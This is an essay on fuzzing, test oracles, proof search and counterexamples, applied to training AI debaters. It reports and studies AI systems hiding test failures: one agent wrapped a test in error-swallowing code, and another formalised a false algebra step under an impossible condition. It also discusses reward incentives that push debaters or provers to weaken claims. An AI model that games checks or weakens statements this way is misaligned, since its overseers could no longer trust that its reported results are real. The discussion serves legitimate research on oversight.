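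CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore that the article discusses, supplies the missing signal. When its language model judges a piece of code safe, the model must state the condition that makes the code safe. Here the condition is that the two channel counts are equal. The system adds this condition to the program as a check, and a fuzzer tries to violate it, with credit for inputs that come closer to doing so. On two benchmarks, the system found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other AI systems. It still depends on the model choosing the right condition, and if the model misinterprets the code, the check will contain the same error.

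### Generators and preconditions

Basic property-based testing uses no feedback from earlier tests. A small program called a generator produces each input from scratch, so the generator alone determines the search distribution.

Random generation causes trouble when a property has a precondition that few inputs meet. For example, to test whether inserting an item into a sorted list gives another sorted list, the tool has to discard every unsorted list. If the generator produces random lists of ten different numbers, only about one in 3.6 million (10!) will be in order. Lists with no elements or one element are always in order, so the remaining lists are mostly very short. This explains the many empty lists in Claessen and Hughes' test.

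*The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for binary search trees, which are branching structures where everything to the left of a value is smaller and everything to the right is larger. For a tree of a given shape with seven different values, only one of the 5,040 ways to arrange the values is valid. A better generator makes only valid trees. It might choose 40 from the range 1 to 100 as the top value, then fill the left side with numbers from 1 to 39 and the right side with numbers from 41 to 100, and continue the same way down each branch.

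Such generators can take a lot of work to write. Testing a compiler, for instance, may require random programs that are well-typed, meaning they don't do things like multiply a number by a word. Random text is almost never well-typed. *Luck*, a paper on a language for writing generators, reports that one handwritten generator for well-typed programs in a very simple language took over 1,600 lines of code.

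Goldstein and colleagues therefore built Palamedes, a tool that derives a generator from the precondition and proves that it can produce every valid value and no others. The proof doesn't cover how often each value appears, which can matter just as much. Suppose the tree generator flips a fair coin at each point to decide whether to stop or add a value, and has a wide range of numbers to choose from. Half of its trees will be empty and another eighth will contain a single value. A tree of ten values that always branches to the right needs 21 particular coin flips, so it will appear about once in two million tests. If only trees of that shape trigger a bug, the generator can produce them, but a run of a few thousand tests will almost certainly miss the bug. Adjusting the probabilities can help a lot. In work presented at the programming conference SPLASH (2025), researchers automatically tuned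 generators to produce more varied inputs and a higher share of valid ones, and found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

### Density: choosing what to generate first

When a property has several preconditions, the order in which a tool handles them can greatly affect how often it generates valid test cases. Suppose a theorem is about two whole numbers below 1,000, where the second is double the first. A tool that picks both at random and then checks them will get a valid pair once in 2,000 attempts on average. If it picks only the first at random and doubles it to get the second, about half of its attempts will succeed, and the rest will fail because the second number is too large.

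*Testing Theorems, Fully Automatically* (Mittelman, Goldstein and Lampropoulos, 2026) presents a way to make this choice without human help. It is designed for Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step. People can spend hours trying to prove a theorem that is false because they misstated it, so it makes sense to look for counterexamples first. QuickChick, Rocq's leading tool for this, can already derive generators, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the order in which the user writes the theorem's assumptions, so two statements that mean the same thing can get very different tests.

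The number of possible orders and generators grows exponentially, so Mittelman and colleagues treat the choice as a scheduling problem. They estimate the density of each relation in the theorem, which is roughly how likely a generator for it is to succeed when its other inputs are arbitrary. In the example above, few arbitrary pairs of numbers satisfy "the second is double the first", so a tool should construct such pairs directly instead of generating arbitrary pairs and checking them. The method then uses these estimates to find the best combination of order and generators. In case studies from the research literature, its tests found bugs about as well as tests that experts had written by hand, and sometimes better.

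This is encouraging for automation, although a high success rate isn't enough to make a generator useful. For example, the coin-flipping tree generator always produces a valid tree, but most of its trees are too small to reveal much.

### A tidy generator that hid a bug

Producing valid and interesting inputs can also go wrong in less obvious ways. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes a bug in the company's database for financial transfers that made some queries return nothing when they should have returned a transfer. The developers had about 20 fuzzers, four of which covered the part that answers queries, but Kyle Kingsbury, an outside tester they hired, found the bug.

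The bug affected queries with two conditions, such as a search for all transfers from a given account with a given label. For each condition, the database has a list of matching transfers in order of time, and it looks for transfers that appear on both lists. If the next match on one list is much later than the next match on the other, the database skips ahead on the list that is behind. A mistake in the skipping code sometimes made the database stop too soon.

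Two of the four fuzzers never combined conditions in this way. The other two did, but they made their transfers from templates. The first template set three fields of a transfer to 1,000,000, 1,000 and 1, the second set them to 2,000,000, 2,000 and 2, and so on. Any transfer that matched a template on one field therefore matched it on the other two. Because the lists always matched, the database never had to skip ahead, and these two fuzzers had zero probability of triggering the bug however long they ran.

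The developers used templates so that they could check an answer by counting the transfers made from each one, without writing a second, simpler version of the database to compare it with. Once they had written that second version and switched to random transfers and queries, the fuzzer reproduced the bug easily. TigerBeetle recommends running broad, simple fuzzers alongside specialised ones, even though the simple ones are less efficient.

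### Treating an escaped bug as a bug in the fuzzer

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern for searching text. The pattern ".abb|b" matches either any character followed by "abb", or a "b" alone. A search of "zabb" for this pattern should return the whole string, but an older version of a popular regex library for the programming language Rust returned only the final "b".

Someone in a 2026 online discussion cited this bug as evidence against fuzzing because their own fuzzer had missed it. The programmer matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, responded by writing another fuzzer. It first found a different bug in the same version of the library, then the one he was looking for. The fuzzer that missed this bug had no oracle for wrong answers.

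The search distribution matters here as well. A fuzzer that builds six-character patterns from "a", "b", the dot and the vertical bar, and four-character strings from "a", "b" and "z", has 4,096 possible patterns and 81 possible strings. At 10,000 runs a second, it could try every combination in about half a minute. If it drew all ten characters from the 95 on an English keyboard, that would take about 190 million years. Other patterns probably trigger the same bug, so a real search would be faster in both cases, but a small alphabet would still help enormously.

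It may also explain why people disagree about how hard regex libraries are to fuzz. Secret Club's *Ring Around The Regex* (2024) cites them as a case where the fuzzer can struggle even when testers do everything right, whereas matklad considers them among the easiest targets. A tester who knows what kinds of patterns reveal bugs can build that knowledge into the generator.

matklad admits that his demonstration is weak evidence for fuzzing, because he knew exactly which bug he was after and that a fuzzer could find it. But he recommends the exercise whenever a bug escapes. Before fixing the program, the developers should change the fuzzer until it can find that bug and related ones. Otherwise they remove one bug and leave the blind spot that let it through.

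The same rule would suit the training of debaters. If developers learn that a false argument survived a debate, they would do better to find out why the debater never tried the objection that refutes it than to add that objection to the training data, since the debater might then learn only that objection. They should then test any remedy on similar flaws that they did not have in mind when designing it.

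### Unlucky runs, restarts and many short strategies

A search that can find a solution may still take far too long because of one bad early choice. Suppose a program has to complete a partly filled grid so that each number appears exactly once in every row and column. It tries a value in one square, works out the consequences, and goes back to try another value when it gets stuck. If an early value is wrong, the program may try millions of combinations in the other squares before changing it.

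In the late 1990s, Gomes, Selman and Kautz added some randomness to the program's choices and ran it many times on the same grid. Some runs finished almost immediately, and others took thousands of times longer. The run times had a heavy tail, which means that extremely long runs were much more common than under a bell curve.

For example, suppose the chance that a run lasts longer than t seconds is 1/√t, for any t of at least one second. Half of all runs finish within four seconds, but one in a hundred lasts more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Very long runs are common enough that the average running time is infinite.

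Restarting largely solves this problem. If the program restarts with new random choices after every four seconds without success, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the average total time falls to six seconds. The chance of needing more than 40 seconds falls from about 16% to one in 1,024, because ten attempts in a row would have to fail.

But restarts help only when different runs make different choices and some can finish before the cutoff. If every solution takes at least ten seconds to find, a program that restarts every four seconds will never find one. Many solvers therefore let later attempts run longer.

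Theorem provers such as Vampire and E apply a similar idea to their search strategies. A strategy is a set of rules for choosing which clauses to combine, and one that works well on some problems can fail on others. Suppose a strategy solves 60% of problems within ten seconds and only another 5% in the next 90. If a second strategy can solve, within ten seconds, a third of the 40% that the first left unsolved after ten seconds, running each for ten seconds solves about 73% of problems in a fifth of the time. Prover developers use this reasoning to draw up schedules that run many strategies for a short time each.

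### What guides a debater

Reward guides a trained debater, and the basic version of debate rewards only winning. In the earlier example, the argument is that a town can afford its disasters because its reserve would cover a flood and would also cover a wildfire. An opponent who asks whether anything else draws on the reserve has nearly found the flaw. But unless it also mentions a year with both disasters, it will probably lose and get the same reward as an opponent who asked about earthquakes.

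A debater rewarded only for a complete refutation faces the same problem as a fuzzer trying to pass a check that compares four bytes at once. Suppose a refutation needs three ideas, and the debater has an independent one in 100 chance of coming up with each. It will produce the full refutation about once in a million debates, so training will rarely have a success to reinforce. If it earned some reward for each idea and could build on the ideas it already had, it would need only about 300 attempts.

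It is hard to give partial credit without knowing where the flaw is. A judge could reward any objection that makes it less confident in the argument, but that would also reward objections that are merely persuasive. CODE-AUGUR suggests a more promising approach, which is to require a debater to state the conditions its argument relies on, such as that the reserve covers the total cost of any one year's disasters. The opponent could then attack a specific claim, and get partial credit for finding a year when costs come close to the reserve's limit. This would fail if the debater left out the condition that mattered.

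Running more copies of the opponent is a simpler remedy, but copies of one model share a search distribution. Suppose a model finds 10% of flaws on a single attempt. If it has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, 20 independent attempts will find about 88% of them. But if it always finds the one kind of flaw that makes up 10% of the total and never finds any other kind, 20 attempts will still find only 10%. The single-attempt success rate is the same in both cases, so developers can't use it to predict how much repetition will help.

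Fresh attempts may still help a debater that misread the argument early and spent the rest of its effort on the wrong step, just as restarts help a grid solver that made a bad guess. Finding flaws that the model never considers requires changing its search distribution. Developers could give different copies different instructions, such as looking for a numerical counterexample or comparing every pair of premises, or use models with different training. This would be closer to a theorem prover's schedule of strategies than to running one strategy 20 times.

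### A debater can read the argument

The comparison with fuzzers may be too pessimistic, because a language model doesn't sample blindly. A model that can read the program in the magic-number example will find the number in the code and enter it on the first try, without needing feedback after each byte. Similarly, a debater that understands the town's argument may notice immediately that the same money appears twice.

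There is good evidence that reading code helps find bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to find bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Over six months, a language-model system that reviewed new code found 45 vulnerabilities, and a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines found 37. The two sets only partly overlapped, so each system missed vulnerabilities that the other found.

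Reading code also guides a search, and it can steer the search away from a flaw. In the Little CMS example, the check on colour models looks sound, so a language model that reads it may accept its logic and move on without considering the wildcard. A fuzzer avoids this problem because its search doesn't depend on whether the code looks sound.

Finding flaws by reading also depends on chance, as the repeated runs on OpenBSD showed. If a debater had a one in 1,000 chance of spotting a particular flaw each time it read an argument, it would need about 3,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

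## Recognising a counterexample when the search meets one

A search can reach a counterexample without recognising it. Suppose a program identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by 4. Years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the program wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. A tester who runs it on every year from 1601 to 3000 will cover 11 such counterexamples, but if the tester checks only for crashes, all 1,400 tests will pass. With the FFmpeg bug, by contrast, a standard tool would have caught the error, but no test triggered it.

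Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of reliably checking a program's output. The research review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains that people rarely know the right answers for a real program in advance, and that working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

### What each oracle can detect

Crashes are the easiest oracle to use, because the operating system reports them whatever the program is for. But many serious errors don't cause a crash. A program that reads the 81st character of an 80-character line will usually get whatever lies next in memory and carry on. A memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer records which parts of memory the program may use, and stops the program when it touches any other part. Its reports are almost always right, but it can miss a stray access that lands in memory the program is using for something else. It also can't detect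 the error in the leap-year program, which handles its memory properly but gives the wrong answer.

A tester needs some knowledge of the right answer to catch a wrong one. A simple test checks a property, such as that every leap year is divisible by 4. The faulty program passes this test because 1900 is divisible by 4. Another kind of test checks a relation between two runs, which testers call a metamorphic relation. The review's example is running the function twice on the same year, which should produce the same result. The faulty program passes that too, since it is wrong about 1900 both times. A tester who knew that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years would catch the mistake, because the program would count 100, but that tester would already know most of the rule the programmer forgot.

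Comparing the program with a second implementation is often easier. matklad considers comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms, and suggests writing a slow, simple version to check the fast one. Any correct calendar program would disagree with the faulty one about 1900. But if the second program's author had half-remembered the same rule, both programs would make the same mistake and the tester would not notice it.

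matklad also argues that anyone designing a reliable system should make sure it has an oracle. TigerBeetle's developers, for instance, made their database's internal timestamps visible to outside testers so that the testers could detect more errors.

### Why general-purpose oracles miss logic bugs

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary properties, which are specific to one program. For example, using memory safely is a universal property, while "every voter can vote only once" is an arbitrary one. Developers can build a detector for a universal property once and use it on any program. But when an election program wrongly accepts someone's second vote, it adds one to a total, just as it does for a legitimate vote, so a detector can't recognise the error from the computer's memory unless it contains the rule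 about voting.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules (called invariants) for how the software should work. Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) reports that one of the bugs from that project was in a helper program for Finder, the macOS file manager. The helper runs with full administrator rights, and any local user could exploit it to change who owned system files and take control of the computer. Apple's newer hardware protections for memory could not stop the attack, because it didn't depend on misusing memory.

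Testers can build an oracle for a particular rule. Site isolation, a security feature in web browsers, handles each website in its own process so that one site can't read another's data. Testers can't easily tell from a browser's output whether it has mixed up two sites. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) therefore describes adding small patches that check the rule while the browser runs. With two such oracles, a fuzzer found four site-isolation bugs in Chrome and Firefox. The patches make a broken rule as easy to detect as a crash, but somebody has to know the rule and write the check.

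### Finding 21 old logic bugs

Anthropic's project, published in December 2026, tested whether language models could find logic bugs without a ready-made oracle. The researchers compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws.
- In informal correctness proofs, it tries to prove in ordinary reasoning that the code obeys its invariants. A step that it can't justify points to a possible bug.
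- In LLM-assisted fuzzing, a fuzzer tries many inputs and uses checks that the model has written.
- In LLM-driven symbolic execution, the model works with a tool that treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and calculates which values would make the program break a rule.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiment's benchmark of 21 bugs that developers had already patched: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unpatched code. In blind trials it had to work out the invariants itself, while in informed trials the researchers told it the invariant.

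The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and succeeded if any of them made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. The patched version served as a very good second implementation, but it existed only because someone had already found the bug. The inputs were scored after each run, so the model couldn't use the scores to learn which ones were counterexamples. Each method had three runs per bug and needed only one success.

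| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 13 overstates what symbolic execution contributed. According to Pogorelec, the model found those bugs while reading the source code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two.

Newer models did much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since Antipov notes that the newer models recall some of the old bugs. Anthropic had the same worry when an earlier model reproduced many old Firefox vulnerabilities, and then looked for new ones. In the 2026 project, the models also found 316 bugs in the old versions of the software besides the 21 in the benchmark. Memory is a less likely explanation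 for these. Of the 316, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers.

### What the jump from 8 to 21 shows

The same model, checking the same code with informal proofs, found 13 more bugs when it was given the invariant. This is probably because much of the difficulty is in stating precisely what must hold, and faulty code is a poor guide to that. Someone who inferred the leap-year rule from the faulty program would conclude that leap years are the years divisible by 4, and could then correctly prove that the program follows this rule.

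But the model may also have learned from the invariant where to look. The researchers gave it the rule that each bug broke, and a compression library may have hundreds of rules. Suppose there are 200 and the model has time to check 40. Even if it could state all 200 perfectly, it would check the broken one only 20% of the time, whereas with the hint it would check that one first. The hint could also remind it of an old bug report.

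Giving the model all 200 invariants without marking the broken one could separate these explanations. If it still found nearly every bug, the main difficulty would be stating the rules. If its score fell back towards eight, the hint probably helped by narrowing the search. The researchers could also supply invariants for correct code and count how often the model reported a bug that wasn't there.

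Even with the invariant, fuzzing found only one bug, which suggests that a correct statement of the rule isn't enough either. Perhaps the model's checks didn't capture the rule, or the fuzzer never produced an input that broke it.

### False alarms

An oracle can also report a bug where there is none. Maaz and colleagues measured how often this happened when an AI agent wrote its own properties for Python packages. The agent infers these properties from a function's documentation, its name and the code that calls it. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the fault is in the code or the test, and reports a bug only when convinced there is one.

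For example, one function splits a table of data into chunks. The agent inferred that joining the chunks should give back the original table, and found that the function returned the first chunk over and over.

The agent tested 933 modules from 100 packages and produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues had a language model score the reports, then took a random sample of 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs, and 32% of the sample to be also worth reporting to the package's maintainers. So 44% were false alarms, and the share among all the reports is probably higher because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. A more detailed scoring system helped a lot, and 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were valid.

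Some false alarms come from a property that is reasonable but wrong. The agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returned a Sunday, and found years when it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The function can give dates in the older Julian calendar, which usually aren't Sundays when read as modern dates. In another package, the agent expected an object called LookupDict to behave like Python's standard dictionary. Its name and design suggested this, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to.

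Even experts can find it hard to decide what counts as a bug. Two members of the team scored the 50 reports independently, and their agreement before discussion was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Checking is also slow. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describe a later phase in which three experts reviewed the most serious reports, taking an average of an hour per bug. At that rate, reviewing all 984 reports would take about 25 working weeks, while the agent produced them in 137 hours. The team also dropped any report that one of the experts was unsure about, which protects maintainers from false alarms but probably discards some real bugs.

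A missed bug is harder to notice than a false alarm because it leaves no report to check, and the program looks correct. In one run, the agent's test passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught and hid any error. When the agent reviewed the test, it noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii describe a deliberate search for missed alarms in Alive2, which checks whether a compiler has preserved a function's meaning while making it faster. They could find false alarms by examining the errors it reported, but to find missed alarms they needed pairs of functions that they knew to be different. They generated a random function, changed it slightly, and ran both versions to confirm that the results differed. If Alive2 then accepted the change, it had missed an error.

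### Checkers that accept something false

Proof checkers can have bugs, even though they seem as trustworthy as an oracle can be. A checker is a program meant to accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and a soundness bug makes it accept something it should reject. In a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, the worst result would be an accepted proof of "false", the statement that can never be true. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who could prove "false" could prove any statement.

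Anthropic's project found soundness bugs in two widely used checkers of program safety. Linux lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, after the eBPF verifier has checked that they are safe. The model found more than 100 soundness bugs in this verifier by attempting informal proofs. Antipov reports that one had been there since 2020. The verifier applied the rule that a valid memory address is never zero even to comparisons of only 32 bits. Half of a 64-bit address can be all zeros when the whole address is not, so a comparison that the verifier treated as impossible could succeed. An attacker could use this to gain higher privileges.

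The other checker was the compiler for Rust, which is supposed to guarantee that code without the keyword "unsafe" never touches invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts even though it reads memory that has already been freed. The flaw had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Once the program existed, Miri, a memory-error detector, could recognise the problem immediately. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, still asked Rust experts to verify the example before he filed a report. An independent checker is valuable here because it is unlikely to share the compiler's mistake.

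A fault can also lie outside what a proof covers. *who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs.

Even a checker with no bugs can only check the statement it receives. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, but such proofs cover only the properties that someone has stated. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case where the statement was wrong. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false algebra step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). When the system translated the step into Lean, it added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and "if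 A, then B" counts as true whenever A is impossible, so the false step could be proved without any error by the checker.

### Vague claims in a debate

A fuzzer applies its oracle to every input it runs. A debater may consider many objections but can state only a few, so it has to recognise a refutation before choosing what to tell the judge. If the debater thinks of the decisive fact in 90% of debates but sees why it matters in only a third of those, the judge will hear that fact in 30% of debates.

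Counterexamples to vague claims are harder to recognise because these claims have no invariant to violate. The town has a reserve of $1 million, and a flood and a wildfire in the same year could cost $1.3 million. These figures refute the claim that the reserve can pay for any disasters that happen this year. But if the debater claims only that the town is financially well prepared for disasters, an opponent could know both figures and not see that they refute anything, since being well prepared might not mean being able to pay for everything. The opponent is in much the same position as the model in the blind trials, which had the faulty code but not the rule the code broke. If the opponent does mention the figures, the other debater can reply that its claim never covered such an unlucky year.

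Requiring debaters to state the conditions their arguments rely on, as CODE-AUGUR requires of its language model, would help here too and give the judge something definite to check.

But a debater could also choose a precise claim that is too weak. "The reserve can pay for any single disaster" is true but doesn't settle whether the town can afford its disasters. A claim about "any year in which costs stay within the plan" might be true by definition, like the algebra step with the impossible condition. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, and a debater rewarded for winning would have a similar incentive. The judge would have to check that the precise claim still answers the original question.

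Judges are also much less reliable than memory-error detectors, whose reports don't depend on how anyone describes the error. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures in specifications that other language models had written. That figure may not carry over to debate, where an opponent would point the failure out. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of refutation, the debater earns no reward for making it, and training may teach the debater to stop looking for it.

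## Completeness: what proof search guarantees and what it costs

A fuzzer may run forever without finding a bug that exists. Some theorem provers, however, are guaranteed to find a contradiction eventually if their assumptions contradict each other. Debate would be much safer if debaters could offer a similar guarantee. But the search can take longer than anyone is able to wait, and there is no general way to calculate how long it will take.

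### A refutation in seven lines

Suppose an inspector knows three things about a smoke detector. Either its alarm works or its battery is flat. If the battery is flat, the light is off. And the light is on. To prove that the alarm works, the prover adds the assumption that it doesn't and looks for a contradiction:

1. The alarm works, or the battery is flat. (known)
2. The battery is not flat, or the light is not on. (known)
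3. The light is on. (known)
4. The alarm does not work. (negation of the goal)
5. The battery is flat. (from 1 and 4)
6. The light is not on. (from 2 and 5)
7. The empty clause. (from 3 and 6)

Each of the last three lines uses a single rule called resolution, which Robinson introduced in 1965. The prover takes two clauses, one containing a statement A and the other its negation, cancels those two parts and joins whatever is left:

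from "A or C" and "not A or D", derive "C or D".

The rule is safe because A must be true or false. If A is true, the second clause can hold only if D does, and if A is false, the first clause can hold only if C does. So if both clauses hold, at least one of C and D is true. In line 7 nothing is left after cancelling, so the four starting clauses can't all be true. So if the inspector's three facts are right, the alarm works.

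### What the guarantee says

Resolution is refutationally complete, which means that a prover can derive the empty clause from any contradictory set of clauses in a finite number of steps. The prover is guaranteed to do so only if it has unlimited time and memory and chooses its steps fairly, so that no possible step is postponed forever.

Suppose a prover is given the facts that 0 is allowed and that if any number x is allowed, so is x + 1. It can derive that 1 is allowed, then 2, then 3, and so on without end. If it always works on the newest clause, it may continue this way forever, even if its clauses also include "the light is on" and "the light is not on", which are one step from a contradiction. Many provers therefore pick short clauses most of the time but regularly pick the oldest unused one.

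Completeness doesn't limit how long a proof search can take. These provers work in first-order logic, the language of "every" and "some", where a statement is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its terms. In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is valid. A complete prover will eventually confirm any valid statement, but it may run forever on one that isn't valid. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable.

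It follows that no program can calculate, from a statement, how long the prover needs to run. With such a program, we could decide whether any statement is valid by running the prover for that long and checking whether it had found a proof. Church and Turing showed that no method can decide this for every statement. A year-long search that finds no proof therefore does not prove that the statement is invalid, though it may be weak evidence of this if the prover usually solves similar problems in minutes.

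### Saturation and running out of time

A search can also end because there is nothing left to derive, which is called saturation. Without line 1, the prover can combine lines 2 and 3 to get "the battery is not flat", and then no further step is possible. Since it can't reach a contradiction, the remaining facts don't imply that the alarm works. For example, the light could be on and the battery charged while the alarm is broken.

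Whether a search saturates can depend on the prover's rules. Suppose the question is whether the counting rules imply that k is allowed, where k is a name that doesn't appear in them. They don't, but a simple prover would derive that 1 is allowed, then 2, then 3, without end. Provers such as Vampire and E can order terms by size and combine clauses only through their largest parts. With a suitable order, they have no step to take here and stop at once. Logicians have proved that this restriction preserves refutational completeness.

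Other shortcuts do not preserve completeness. These provers run schedules of short strategies, some of which discard long clauses to save memory. If such a search runs out of inferences without finding a contradiction, the prover should report that it gave up, because a contradiction may have depended on a discarded clause. From the outside, this looks much like saturation, since in both cases the prover stops with nothing left to try.

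### A refutation too long to write down

Even when a refutation exists, it may be far too long to write. If 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, some hole must contain at least two. To prove this by resolution, the prover assumes the opposite, that every pigeon has a hole and no two share one. Encoding that assumption takes 561 clauses. There are 11 that require each pigeon to be in some hole, and 550, one for each combination of a hole and a pair of pigeons, that forbid both pigeons from being in that hole.

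In 1985 Haken proved that the shortest resolution refutation of the pigeonhole problem grows exponentially with the number of holes. For large enough n, a refutation for n holes needs at least cⁿ clauses, where c is a fixed number greater than 1. If c were only 1.05, a refutation for 1,000 holes would need more than 10²¹ clauses, and a computer writing a billion of them every second would take almost 50,000 years. Better search guidance can't get below this bound, because it applies even to the shortest refutation.

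People find the pigeon problem easy because they can count. Ten holes with at most one pigeon each hold at most ten pigeons, so an eleventh won't fit. Resolution has no rule for counting, but in 1976 Cook showed that adding just one rule, which allows new definitions, is enough to produce short proofs here.

Cook's proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. The first round removes pigeon 11 and hole 10. If another pigeon was in hole 10, it moves to the hole that pigeon 11 left. This leaves ten pigeons in nine holes, still without sharing. After nine rounds, two pigeons are in one hole, which contradicts the assumption that no pigeons share. The definitions give the prover a name for "pigeon i is in hole j after the move", so it can reason about each new arrangement as it did about the last. The proof's length grows only as a fixed power of n.

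Both versions of resolution are complete, but what the prover can find in practice depends heavily on which moves it is allowed. More permissive rules can also make the search harder, because a prover that can define anything has an enormous number of possible definitions to consider, most of them useless. A short proof may therefore exist but be hard to find.

### Looking for a case where the claim fails

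If a conjecture is false, it makes more sense to look for a countermodel than for a proof. A countermodel is an imaginary world in which the assumptions are true and the conjecture is false. Mace4 is a standalone tool for finding countermodels, while Nitpick works inside the proof assistant Isabelle. Such tools try worlds containing one object, then two, then three, and so on.

Suppose someone conjectures that the order of multiplication never matters in a group. A group is a set of objects with an operation like multiplication. The grouping of a product makes no difference, one object leaves the others unchanged, and every object has one that undoes it. The tool finds no countermodel with five or fewer objects, but it finds one with six. An example is the group of six ways to rearrange three cards. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, but making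 the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

If the tool has ruled out every possibility up to size five, it has proved that no group that small is a countermodel. A fuzzer that sampled many small groups would not have proved this. But the proof doesn't cover larger groups, and searching each larger size takes more computation. There are 16 possible multiplication tables for two objects and about 10²⁸ for six, although the tools can rule out most of them without building them.

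Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling tool Alloy, argues that most mistakes in software designs have small counterexamples. He calls this the small scope hypothesis. It seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but triggering the FFmpeg bug required a frame with 65,536 slices.

Some false conjectures have no finite countermodel. One example is the claim that if a rule turns different objects in a set into different objects in the same set, it must produce every object in the set. This is true of any finite set, because if the rule missed an object, there would be too few results for each object to have its own. But on the whole numbers starting from 0, "add one" turns different numbers into different numbers and never produces 0. A tool that only searches finite sets will never find that counterexample, even if it tries every size.

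A prover might still settle this case by saturating. In other cases, neither the search for a proof nor the search for a finite countermodel ever ends. Such cases must exist, because otherwise we could decide every statement by running both searches in parallel until one finished.

### Counterexamples after 900 million successes

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any n of at least 2, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 8, for example, is 2 × 2 × 2, so it has three. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, exactly five have an odd number of prime factors.

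The conjecture holds for more than 900 million consecutive values of n. In 1958 Haselgrove proved it false without finding a counterexample, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, where the numbers with an even count of prime factors lead by one. The conjecture also fails for most of the next 300,000 or so values. A tester choosing random values below a billion would probably find a counterexample within several thousand attempts, but would first have to know to search that high.

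The Mertens conjecture is harder still. It concerns positive whole numbers that no prime divides more than once. It states that, for every n above 1, the count of such numbers up to n with an even number of prime factors differs from the count with an odd number by less than √n. Up to 10, three have an even number (1, 6 and 10) and four have an odd number (2, 3, 5 and 7), so the counts differ by 1, well below √10.

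Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding an n for which it fails. The difference, divided by √n, behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves. They calculated the frequencies of 2,000 of these waves very precisely and proved that somewhere enough of them peak together to push the total above 1. In 2016 Hurst checked every n up to 10¹⁶ and found no counterexample. Checking values of n one by one could have gone on for decades more, and each value that passed would have made the false conjecture seem more likely to be true.

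### How AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the example, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

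The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explains it in terms of whether a map can be reversed locally and globally. A spiral staircase illustrates the difference. On any short stretch, each step is above a different point on the floor, but someone who climbs several turns will pass above the same point more than once.

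A map can be reversed near a given point if a number called its Jacobian determinant isn't zero there. The Jacobian conjecture stated that if a polynomial map has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it globally, so two different inputs can never have the same output.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives Alpöge's map in full. It turns three numbers x, y and z into

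- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

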